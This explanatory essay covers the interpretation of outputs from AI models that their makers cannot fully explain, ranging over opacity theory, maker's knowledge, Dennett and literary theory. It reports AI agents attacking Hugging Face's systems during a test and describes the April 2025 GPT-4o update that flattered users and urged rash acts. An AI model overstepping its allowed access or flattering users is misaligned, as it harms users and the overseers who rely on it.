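# Interpreting AI outputs when the makers cannot explain how they were produced

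## What developers know and do not know about a trained model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Such models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people also use them to write software, sort job applications and operate other programs. Their makers, the people and organisations that design and train them, choose a model's structure and training material but do not write the rules by which it answers a question. They often cannot say what internal procedure led to a particular answer. An output is a text, image, decision, proof or action that a system produces on one occasion. To interpret an output is to work out what it means, what it is for or why it came about, from evidence that does not settle the question by itself. A reader puzzled by an output may not be able to get an explanation from the model's maker.

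Suppose a parent asks a chatbot which telescope to buy for a ten-year-old, and it suggests starting with binoculars and leaving the telescope for next year. The advice is reasonable, but the parent may want to know why the model gave it. The model may have reproduced a tip found on hundreds of astronomy pages. Its computation may have taken into account the child's age and the price of a decent telescope. A late stage of training may have made thrifty suggestions more likely. Or the first word may have been picked by chance, with the rest following from it. All of these explanations fit the answer, so the parent cannot decide between them, and asking the chatbot would only produce another output to interpret. The people who made the model are best placed to know, so it helps to look at what they did.

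### From text to weights and back

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed, numbered list. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the list comes next. It does this through many layers of additions, multiplications and a few simple fixed functions. The result depends on the weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each value in one layer counts towards each value in the next. Large models have billions or trillions of weights. Nobody knows how to pick good weights in advance, so researchers start with random ones and give the model the simple task of predicting the next word in snippets from an enormous collection of text, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains.

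One step of this training goes as follows. The snippet reads "the moon orbits the", the next token in the text is "Earth", and a half-trained model gives "Earth" a probability of 0.10. The training program turns this into a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability, here about 2.30. A perfect prediction would have a penalty of zero. Calculus then yields a slope for every weight, which is the rate at which the penalty would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight a tiny distance against its slope:

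new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

After the step, "Earth" might have a probability of 0.11, and the penalty would be about 2.21. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, trillions of times on different snippets. The makers then continue training with example conversations and with scores for good and bad answers, and similar adjustments turn the text predictor into something that answers questions.

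No one decides during training that a parent's question about telescopes should lead to binoculars. The weights change automatically, and Buijsman and Durán (2024) write in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that there are too many for anyone to monitor the process directly. The same training recipe can also produce different networks. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites experiments on neural networks in which changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could alter the result as much as using entirely new random starting weights.

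Answering a question does not change the model's trained weights. The program converts the question into tokens, usually along with instructions that the chatbot's operator has placed before it and the user does not see. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program draws one at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and the makers or operators can adjust it. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Suppose the model gave "Binoculars" a probability of 0.35 and "A" 0.40. On another draw, the answer might have begun "A small reflector" and recommended a telescope. Havlík notes that with fixed weights the network itself is in theory deterministic. The chance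 comes from the sampling settings and, on a smaller scale, from rounding differences in the hardware. So the answer may have been binoculars partly because of which token the program happened to draw.

Developers can read every weight, record every intermediate value behind the word "Binoculars", and store the random draw. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, but notes that the numbers do not amount to an explanation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said in a 2023 statement quoted by Havlík that its researchers understand the mathematics of a trained network exactly but do not understand why that mathematics leads to the behaviour they see.

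### A network small enough to read

It can seem odd that someone might know every number and every step and still not know how a thing works. A network with nine numbers in it shows how this happens. Let x and y each be 1 if some statement is true and 0 if it is false. The network should output 1 when exactly one of them is true. It has two internal units, h1 and h2:

- h1 = 1 if x + y is above 0.5, otherwise 0
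- h2 = 1 if x + y is above 1.5, otherwise 0
- output = 1 if h1 − h2 is above 0.5, otherwise 0

| x | y | x + y | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The unit h1 means "at least one", h2 means "both", and the last line means "at least one but not both". The designer can explain that the network gave 0 for two true statements because h2 came on and cancelled h1. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that simple threshold units like these, wired together, can compute any logical function.

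In a second network, h1 is 1 if x − y is above 0.5, h2 is 1 if y − x is above 0.5, and the output is 1 if h1 + h2 is above 0.5. The four outputs are the same as before, but h1 now means "x without y" and h2 means "y without x". Comparing outputs therefore cannot show which of the two networks is in use, but reading the weights can.

A third version is harder even for someone with the weights in front of them. Go back to the first network and, in place of h1 and h2, let it carry forward two mixtures:

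- p = 0.8 h1 + 0.2 h2
- q = 0.3 h1 + 0.7 h2
- output = 1 if 2p − 2q is above 0.5, otherwise 0

Since 2p − 2q equals h1 − h2, the outputs again stay the same. But p is 0 when neither statement is true, 0.8 when one is and 1.0 when both are, while q is 0, 0.3 and 1.0 in the same three cases. One could loosely label p "at least one" and q "both", but these labels miss that the output depends on the difference between p and q.

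The training penalty depends only on the outputs, so it would be the same for all three arrangements and would not favour the one with tidy names. (Real networks use functions with a slope instead of these hard thresholds, because gradient descent needs slopes, and this adds more in-between values.) In the first network, a person started with the ideas "at least one" and "both" and picked numbers to fit them. Nobody did this for a model with billions of trained weights. If its parts stand for anything, someone has to find that out afterwards, without a list of what to look for. This is harder because, as Quanta Magazine reports, researchers have found separate clusters of components that do exactly the same job, and cases where switching off one part led other parts to take over its function.

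For years most specialists thought that individual units in trained language models typically combined several unrelated ideas. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, disputes this. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, had earlier helped to build the case he now rejects. One well-known unit in an image model responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. He argues that it responds to a V-shaped outline that both share. In 2023 he interpreted 1.7 per cent of the units in an early language model, GPT-2 XL; according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

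Those two figures do not measure the same thing with the same tools, and the AI commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against reading the recent numbers as a like-for-like jump. Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The dispute over p and q raised the same question of how loose a label can be before it stops explaining anything. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, estimated that researchers understand under 0.01 per cent of top models' inner workings, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). There is no agreed unit for counting such a share,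 so his figure is best read as an expert's judgement of how much remains to be understood. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right about the units, a maker would have a name for most of the parts that were active when the model produced "Binoculars", but would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce it.

### Opaque to whom, and in what respect

Philosophers of science call this situation opacity. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defined it for computer simulations, such as those of weather, galaxies or economies, relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to a person X at time t if and only if X does not know, at t, every element of the process that is "epistemically relevant", which roughly means that it bears on knowing the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature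 makes it impossible to know all of these elements. A process can therefore be more opaque to a parent than to an engineer, or opaque this year but not in ten years.

A process can meet this definition even when a record of it exists. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg wrote that this would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and one would still have to find turbulence or temperature somewhere in it. Investigators faced a similar problem after AI agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face in July 2026 while they were supposed to be solving a test. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in September, the investigators had so much material on what the agents had done that they had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents, which the investigators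 described as often unreliable.

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) argues that Humphreys's definition leaves unclear which elements of a process are relevant. If we divide the process coarsely, the elements are few and easy to know: the program computed probabilities, then drew a token. By that count, the binoculars answer is hardly opaque to its makers. If we divide it into single multiplications, there are far too many for anyone to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Learning that the forty-billionth product came to 0.0031 would not help the parent. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This suits the interpreter's problem better, because the makers know the coarse description and can look up any fine one, but lack an intermediate description comparable to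 "h2 came on and cancelled h1". Beisbart's definition also treats opacity as a matter of degree, as San Pedro does in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*.

Whether this opacity is essential depends on the same choice. No one could ever check by hand all the arithmetic behind one paragraph of a chatbot's answer, but nobody has shown that the middle description is out of human reach. Humphreys accepted that a simulation would stop being opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions to its equations, so at least some opacity depends on the tools people have at the time.

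Jenna Burrell, who studies information technology and society, distinguished three sources of this ignorance in a 2016 article on machine learning. The first is secrecy, when a company keeps its weights, training data or instructions to itself. The second is lack of training, when the information is available but the person reading it does not understand code or statistics. The third is the scale and character of machine learning, in which the calculation runs over a huge number of quantities at once and does not divide into steps of the size that people reason in. Secrecy and lack of training affect the parent but have little or no effect on the maker, although a firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model is a user in this respect and may know as little as its customers. Scale affects everyone, including the maker. Even if a law forced companies to publish every weight and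 everyone learned to read code and statistics, the engineers would still be unable to say why the answer was binoculars.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel (2020) sets aside secrecy and lack of training and considers only the opacity that remains for skilled makers and users. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, meaning its high-level rules for getting from input to output. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with a particular machine and data. A person can have any one of these without the others. In Creel's example of a run-level failure, cosmic rays corrupted the data stored on a balloon-borne telescope, so the result was wrong even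 though the algorithm and code were correct.

For the binoculars answer, makers know the most about the run, and users know the least. A maker who has kept the logs knows the hidden instructions, the settings and the random draw, while the parent has only the text on the screen. At the structural level, the maker can read the program that does the multiplying and can, in principle, trace any value through the layers. At the functional level, Creel points out that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms. The makers chose and understand the learning algorithm, here gradient descent. The learned algorithm is whatever procedure the weights now carry out. Makers who say they know how their model works and makers who say they do not may both be right, if they are talking about different algorithms. Creel writes that someone with an image and the weights of a network that classifies pictures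 could trace every unit's response and predict the label, at least in a small network, but it would still be unclear why the network succeeds or how much each unit contributed.

Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, doubts that engineers can always reconstruct the cause of a language model's failure, as investigators do after an aeroplane crash. He argues that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to a model's output as they happen, and that after a failure it is not clear that anyone can be confident which prompts or internal states caused it. Aircraft carry recorders designed for this purpose, and he sees no equivalent for language models. A maker's logs partly serve the same purpose, but they record what happened at the level of the run. Aircraft investigators also have a theory of how wings and engines work, which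 helps them interpret the recorder's data.

### What the makers say

Some makers say openly that they lack such a theory. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". When a model summarises a financial document, he wrote, its makers have no precise idea why it uses certain words and not others, or why it sometimes makes a mistake. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built". According to a footnote, the makers set the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the high-level training algorithm. The rest emerges from these, much as a plant's exact shape emerges from its species, water, sunlight and a trellis.

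The essay argues for more research into the insides of models. Anthropic does this research and hoped to turn it into a commercial advantage, so Amodei had a reason to stress the gap. Still, this is awkward for a company to say about its own product, and researchers elsewhere describe their position in much the same way. His claim that this ignorance is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is easier to doubt. Engineers ran steam engines long before thermodynamics explained them, as Dean Ball points out in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. However, although the early engineers lacked a general theory of heat, they could open the engine and say what the valve was for, because somebody had put it there for that purpose.

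The statements from 2026 are blunter, but they address different questions. On 1 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote of his company's upcoming model that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". He was referring to AI's effects on the world, which could be uncertain even if developers understood every part of the model. A few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*, he warned that AI is becoming harder for humans to understand and control. Axios collected two remarks more relevant to interpreting a model's outputs. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group that does not make these models, said that developers cannot design specific behaviours as they would in ordinary software because "you're sort of growing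 it." Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for hidden faults in the company's models, wrote that auditing them "is starting to get really hard" and will need new techniques, such as ones that look inside the models.

Hubinger's remark is the most telling here because it concerns testing a model and watching what it does, which is the makers' usual substitute for knowing how it works. Between them, these people could tell the parent what data the model had trained on, what sort of answer the later training had rewarded, what instructions came before the question and how the random sampling turned out. They could not say whether anything in the model had weighed a ten-year-old's patience against the price of a telescope, or whether the sentence only reads as if something had. What can an interpreter go by when the people who built the system can supply the first kind of fact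 but not the second?

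## Why makers were expected to understand what they make

People take questions about a machine to its maker because the maker can usually answer them. A locksmith can say why a lock sticks, and whoever built a spreadsheet can usually find out why a total is wrong. Philosophers use the term "maker's knowledge" for the understanding people expect someone to have of a thing from having made it. Esposito, in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, traces the idea from Hippocrates through Francis Bacon to the twentieth century. He puts Giambattista Vico (1668–1744) at its centre. Vico taught rhetoric at the University of Naples and used the idea as the basis for a general theory of what humans can know.

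### The true and the made

In a short Latin treatise of 1710, Vico claimed that the ancient Romans used *verum* (the true) and *factum* (the made) interchangeably. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, calls the philology dubious, but Vico himself equated the true with the made. He thought that having a science of something means knowing how it comes to be. In his view, God understands everything because he made everything and holds all its elements, inside and out. Humans see things only from outside, and Vico compared their knowledge to a painting and God's to a sculpture. Humans do better in geometry because they invented its objects. In physics they get furthest with experiments, because an experimenter makes something similar to what happens in nature.

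Vico directed this principle against René Descartes, who had based knowledge on clear and distinct ideas, starting from the certainty that he was thinking. Vico answered that a person can be certain of thinking without knowing how thinking comes about. The mind does not make itself in knowing itself, so "it does not know the genus or mode by which it makes itself" (in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico*). In his main work, the *New Science* of 1725, he applied the principle to history, arguing that people can understand laws, languages and institutions because people made them.

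For the makers of ordinary things, the reasoning is short:

1. Whoever makes a thing knows its parts and the order in which they go together.
2. Whoever knows the parts and their order understands the thing.
3. So makers understand what they make.

The argument is valid, and it works for a clockmaker, who knows what each wheel does because she chose it for a job. With a trained model, "parts" can mean two things. If the parts are the weights, premise 1 is true, since the makers can look up every one of them. But premise 2 is false, because someone can know all the numbers in even a tiny network without knowing what its middle units stand for. If the parts are working components, such as a unit that means "at least one", premise 2 is plausible but premise 1 is false, because nobody put such components there. The argument works only where both senses of "part" refer to the same things, as they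 do when a person has selected each part for a purpose.

In 2010, the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterial cell with a synthetic genome. Esposito recounts that its scientists wrote into the DNA a sentence from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot build, I cannot understand." This well-known slogan means that building is necessary for understanding. Anyone who relies on makers to understand what they make needs the converse to be true, that building is enough for understanding. The slogan makes it easy to miss that the converse does not follow.

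Vico asserted both, but he had a stricter idea of making than an engineer has. His model of a maker is God, who arranges every element. The engineers who train a language model set up a procedure that arranges the elements. Vico could therefore deny that they made the learned algorithm, without giving up his principle. But the principle would then not assure the parent with the telescope question that the company behind the chatbot understands it.

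In *Between Bacon and Descartes*, Akan and Şar (2026) apply the principle to language models, arguing that the models did not create the human world of laws, myths and customs, and so can pick up statistical patterns in it without grasping what they mean. Modern historians did not make Roman law either, but Vico held that they can understand it because the principles of the human world lie in the human mind, which they share with the lawgivers. Whether a model trained on human writing shares enough of that mind is disputed, and the principle does not settle it. Engineers face a similar difficulty in understanding the models, since they cannot assume that the procedures in the weights resemble their own thinking.

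A maker may know the *recipe* (how to produce the thing), the *purpose* (what its makers wanted it to do) and the *mechanism* (how it does what it does). A clockmaker knows all three, because she cannot follow her recipe without attending to the mechanism. The makers of the chatbot know the recipe, and they know the purpose in outline, since they wanted helpful answers, though probably none of them had a view on binoculars. But they can follow their recipe without knowing the mechanism.

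### Recipes without mechanisms

Even before AI, makers sometimes could not explain how their products worked. When Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, its chemists knew how to make it and what it was good for, but not how it worked. The mechanism was unknown until 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from producing prostaglandins, substances that play a part in pain and fever. This case is still consistent with Vico's principle that makers understand what they make, because the chemists understood the small molecule they had made and lacked knowledge only of the human body, which they had not made.

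Large industries seem to be a harder case. Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that the number of people who contribute to the few possessions of an ordinary labourer "exceeds all computation". *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* takes this as an early description of a process that nobody can survey from input to output. The essay also gives a contrasting example from the French Revolution, when Gaspard de Prony divided the calculation of enormous mathematical tables among many human computers. Each needed to understand only their own step, while a leading mathematician could oversee the whole and, in principle, check all of it. Charles Babbage later used this arrangement as the model for his calculating engine.

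No single person knows how a labourer's coat was made, but somebody understands each step, so a patient enquirer could question the shepherd, the dyer and the weaver and piece the story together. Developers of AI models also divide their work, among people who collect text, run the training and score answers. An enquirer who questioned all of them would learn a great deal about how the model was trained and what it was made for. None of them could explain the mechanism that produces its outputs, because no member of staff devised it.

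A clear older example comes from electronics. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a process like natural selection to find one on a real chip, rather than designing it himself, as he describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). Engineers can rewire this kind of chip by loading a string of bits into it. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

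The process began with random strings. The program loaded each one into the chip, played the tones and measured how well the output distinguished them. It then combined the more successful strings, with some random changes, to produce the next generation. After about 3,500 generations, the circuit distinguished the tones well. It had no clock, the regular pulse that keeps the parts of most digital circuits in step. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) notes that it also had no external components.

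Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing them at a constant value and checking whether performance suffered. Many had no effect. A few mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the cells that did the work, so some physical influence in the silicon that the wiring diagram leaves out must have linked them. In *Creatures from primordial silicone*, the journalist Clive Davidson describes a related circuit that told the spoken word "go" from "stop". He reports that Thompson did not know how it worked and that it had no designer he could ask.

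None of the earlier excuses applies to Thompson. He knew every detail of the recipe and had defined the purpose himself. The work involved no human body and no large workforce, and the circuit had only a hundred cells. It was opaque because he produced it by a search that scored only results, as gradient descent does. In one respect he was worse off than the makers of a language model, because the 1,800 bits did not fully describe his circuit, whereas a model's weights and the program that runs them describe its calculation almost completely. He could learn something about the mechanism by switching parts off, but having made the circuit gave him no advantage over an outsider with the chip, who could do the same.

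### The inventor as another user

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had by then generalised this point about inventors. He argued in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* (1990) that interpreting texts, people, tools and living organisms is one practice with the same rules and pitfalls. The interpreter relies mainly on assuming that the thing being interpreted is good at something.

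Dennett used the example of the Antikythera mechanism, an assembly of bronze gears from an ancient Greek shipwreck discovered in 1900. It might have been a clock or the machinery for a moving statue. Researchers calculated how fast its wheels would have turned relative to one another and found that the periods matched what astronomers of the time knew about the motions of the planets. Dennett takes the fact that it would have been a good planetarium as proof that it was one.

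His other main example is the cerce, a device that medieval builders somehow used to build cathedral vaults. The architectural historian Viollet-le-Duc took it for a movable piece of staging. John Fitchen, a later historian, objected that it would have been too weak when extended, and that using it this way would have left irregularities that the vaults don't have. He concluded that it was only an adjustable template, and supported this by working out a better way to hold up the stones. Similarly, the claim that an odd tool is a cherry-pitter is weaker if the tool would pit cherries badly.

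Both examples still depend partly on the makers. The mechanism is a good planetarium when judged by the astronomy of its own day, and Fitchen relied on which marks builders left in the stone and which they did not. An interpreter can do without the inventor's testimony here but still needs to know something about the inventor's world.

Dennett also questioned how much an inventor's testimony is worth when it is available. Someone may set out to build a new alarm clock and end up with a paperweight. Alan Turing and John von Neumann did not plan a word processor, but their computing machine makes an excellent one. The inventor, he wrote, is "just another user, only circumstantially and defeasibly privileged" in knowing what a device does. Inventors usually know more than other people because of their position, but other evidence can outweigh what they say. Dennett was once in a similar position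 while umpiring a baseball game, when he jerked his thumb to signal "out" while shouting "safe" and could not say which he had meant. He decided for the shout because he was more practised at speaking than at hand signals, and remarked that anyone else could have made the same judgement.

Dennett's closest case to a trained model is a robot that does something ambiguous. We can first ask what it ought to have meant, given its situation. If that fails, we can ask its designers, but they may have lost the blueprints, or the robot's design may have changed in response to its environment in ways they did not foresee and can no longer decipher. Their opinions are then valuable evidence but may not settle the matter, and someone who studies the robot in its present surroundings may interpret it better than they can. Designers normally had blueprints when Dennett wrote this, whereas the makers of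 a language model never had one for the part it learned.

Dennett discussed design with no designer. A biologist who asks why a bird lays four eggs looks for a reason why four would serve it better than three or five, although no one ever had that reason in mind. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had complained that one can always invent such a story. Dennett agreed that a plausible story proves nothing by itself, but replied that it leads to further predictions, which may turn out false.

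### Can one do without the designer?

Dennett's examples do not fully support his conclusion that we attribute function more reliably when we ignore what the inventor says and the records of development. Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen objected in 2008 that people do not reason this way and should not, because designers' intentions are indispensable for a simple and precise interpretation. León and Lawler (2019) describe these objections and defend Dennett against them in *La hermenéutica artefactual de Daniel Dennett*.

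In a 1999 psychology experiment, Deborah Kelemen told people about a device built to stretch shrunken clothes, which a friend now used to stretch his back. Most participants still said it was for stretching clothes. Several researchers hold that children judge by original purpose from about the age of five or six. Other experiments favour Dennett. When an inventor ties nylon strips to a stick to make a mop, people are reluctant to call it a mop, since nylon does not soak up water. When many people in a story adopt a new use for an object, participants tend to treat that use as its function. Vaesen and van Amerongen pointed out that even the psychologists on Dennett's side count the designer's intention as one factor among others.

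Some ancient jars from Baghdad have the parts needed to work as electric batteries. Yet archaeologists generally believe that people kept scrolls in them, because some of the other equipment a battery would have required is missing and chemical analysis found no sign of the reaction. An object can be well suited to a use that nobody put it to. On a DVD player, we find the play button by its colour, its triangle or the word "play", and we read these as messages from a designer who wanted us to understand.

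León and Lawler answer that Dennett was recommending a method based on the best of ordinary practice, so he can accept that people sometimes reason otherwise. The designer we have in mind for the DVD player, they say, may be hypothetical. When engineers take apart a competitor's product, they ask what a sensible designer would have wanted, and the answer can be useful even if no actual person wanted it. They also quote an example of Dennett's in which history matters. Some early word-processing machines contained a chip that was a complete computer, because installing one was cheaper than designing something simpler, and Martians who did not know the prices would misjudge what the machine was for. León and Lawler concede that, on Dennett's view, the Baghdad jars may have had functions remote from anything people did, and they call this a genuine point of attack.

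The defence works, but it makes Dennett's claim more modest. A hypothetical designer helps only if the interpreter supplies the right beliefs, prices and aims, which come from the actual history. If the interpreter knows little of that history, several hypothetical designers may fit the same object equally well.

### An update that flattered

In April 2025, OpenAI had to interpret its own product. It had updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that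 took about 24 hours.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most tests before the update's release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what pleases them, and relied on the positive results. If users decide what a thing is for, as Dennett held, the trial was evidence that the update was an improvement. But OpenAI's Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so the company could recognize the behavior as a fault despite the positive results.

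This favours Vaesen and van Amerongen, though less than it might seem. We can see without the Model Spec that an adviser who encourages rash decisions is a bad one, and Dennett's method, which looks at harms and benefits in actual use, would lead to the same verdict. But his method would not show whether the flattery was an accident. A hypothetical designer who wanted a good adviser would not have wanted it, but one who wanted people to keep coming back might have built it on purpose. To know whether to blame OpenAI for a mistake or a policy, we have to ask what its staff intended. Most of the evidence is the company's own account, and the company had an interest in calling the flattery an accident, but its withdrawal of the update within days fits that account.

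OpenAI could not work out what had gone wrong from the purpose alone. Its first explanation, reproduced on the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison called this "relatively thin". Three days later, OpenAI published a longer account, which Willison (2025) compared to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

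A made-up calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose training scores each answer by (1 − w) × quality + w × approval, where w is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer has quality 0.8 and approval 0.5, and a flattering one has quality 0.6 and approval 0.9.

| w | candid answer | flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If w starts at 0.10 and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together put the flattering answer ahead. Training then makes flattery more likely, though nobody asked for it. As with the four eggs, the behaviour arose because the process rewarded it, and no one had that reason in mind.

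OpenAI's explanation is also open to Gould and Lewontin's complaint. OpenAI called it an "early assessment": the changes "may have played a part", and user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen the model's memory of earlier chats make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. In its post, OpenAI does not report retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have been the obvious test. Still, only OpenAI could have formed this hypothesis with any confidence, because only it knew which signals it had added. OpenAI was a privileged user in Dennett's sense. It had learned about the flattery from watching people use the product, and it had training records and an earlier version to go back to.

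Those training records can explain why flattery became more common, but not what happens inside the model when it flatters someone. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval, but OpenAI's account of reward signals does not establish that the models have such an aim. Suppose the parent had written that weekend that they had set their heart on the most expensive telescope in the shop, and the model had replied that this was a wonderful choice. OpenAI could have given the same message to the old and new versions a thousand times each and estimated how much the update had raised the chance of such praise. It could not have determined whether anything in the model had assessed the telescope on this occasion.

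## Whether a text without an author's intention has a meaning

Suppose the parent buys a telescope after all for £180, and a spare eyepiece, the small lens you look through, for £20. The parent asks the chatbot what to do if the two do not match, and it answers, "If the eyepiece does not fit the telescope, send it back." The word "it" could refer to either purchase. If a friend wrote this, we could ask which one they meant. The chatbot's makers cannot say which one the model had in mind, or whether it had anything in mind.

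We can ask what the words mean, what a speaker meant by them, and why the model produced them. The answers can differ even in ordinary conversation. If a tired passenger says "turn left" while pointing right, the words mean left, the passenger meant right, and tiredness caused the mix-up. Philosophers call what the words mean on an occasion *semantic* meaning, and what the person meant to convey *speaker* meaning.

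When a model's makers cannot explain how it produced a sentence, it is hard to find out why it did, and it remains open whether the model meant anything by the sentence. (Whether models have beliefs and aims at all is a separate dispute.) The words still seem to have a meaning, because anyone who knows English can read them without the makers' help. But many philosophers and critics hold that words mean something on a particular occasion only because someone meant something by them. If they are right, anyone who doubts that the model meant something must also doubt that its words have a meaning.

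### Critics who dismissed the author

Literary critics have long had to read texts whose authors could not or would not explain them. According to *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, an article in PMLA, engineers who work with AI now face kinds of ambiguity and opacity more familiar to critics than to computer scientists.

In 1946 the critic William Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley gave the name "intentional fallacy" to judging a poem by what its author intended. They thought that critics usually cannot find out the intention, and should not use it as a standard even when they can. In T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock", the speaker says he has heard mermaids singing, which may allude to a line about hearing mermaids that John Donne wrote three centuries earlier. Eliot was alive, so a critic could have asked him. Wimsatt and Beardsley denied that his reply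 would settle the matter, because a poem consists of public words that readers can study for themselves.

In "The Death of the Author" (1967), Roland Barthes took a sentence about femininity from a story by Balzac and asked who was speaking. It might be the story's hero, Balzac the man, Balzac the author, or the received wisdom of the time. Barthes thought we can never know. He described a text as a fabric of quotations from countless places in the culture, which come together only in the reader.

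That description fits a chatbot more literally than it fits Balzac, because a model's weights come from an enormous collection of other people's writing. The full title of Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025) adds that the theory was "just a few decades early". David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology, argued in Noema in 2025 that AI ends the author's role as guarantor of what a text means. In his view, people who dismiss chatbot text because nobody stands behind it are relying on a modern idea of authorship, and readers have always made the meaning. Critics who share this view use "logocentrism" for the assumption that writing is a copy of living speech or thought. *Does Writing have a Future?* is an attempt to think about language models without that assumption.

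However, Wimsatt and Beardsley made an exception for practical messages, which succeed only if we correctly infer the intention, and Barthes was writing about language that no longer aims to act directly on the world. An instruction to send something back is a practical message that does aim to act on the world, so neither essay gives the parent a reason to stop caring about intention. The parent needs to know which parcel to post, and being told that the reader makes the meaning doesn't help with that.

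### The poem on the beach

Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took the opposite side in "Against Theory", a 1982 essay in the journal *Critical Inquiry*. They claimed that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning" (quoted in Katz 2023, *Presence in Language Learning Models*). On this view, semantic meaning and speaker meaning are the same thing.

Knapp and Michaels asked the reader to imagine walking along a beach and finding lines in the sand that spell out a stanza of Wordsworth. One could read it without thinking about who wrote it. Then a wave washes up and, as it goes back, leaves the second stanza underneath. Now the reader needs an explanation. Either some agent wrote the lines, such as a living sea or the ghost of Wordsworth, or they appeared by accident. If they appeared by accident, Knapp and Michaels said, the marks are not words and only look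 like them. Michaels has put some version of the claim about intention into almost everything he has published since, according to *What if?*, a reply by a critic whose book he had discussed.

In June 2023 *Critical Inquiry* returned to the essay with *Again Theory*, an online forum about chatbots edited by Matthew Kirschenbaum. Knapp and Michaels applied their old argument to chatbots. As Katz summarises their position, what ChatGPT produces is not really text, and anyone who takes it to mean something is under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant and harmless one.

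Katz doubts the axiom even for human authors. A student writing an essay for a class intends, first of all, to complete the assignment and get a decent grade. A teacher may see that the student borrowed academic phrases without noticing how they clash with other phrases from school. This may be the best reading of the essay, but the student would not recognise it as what she meant.

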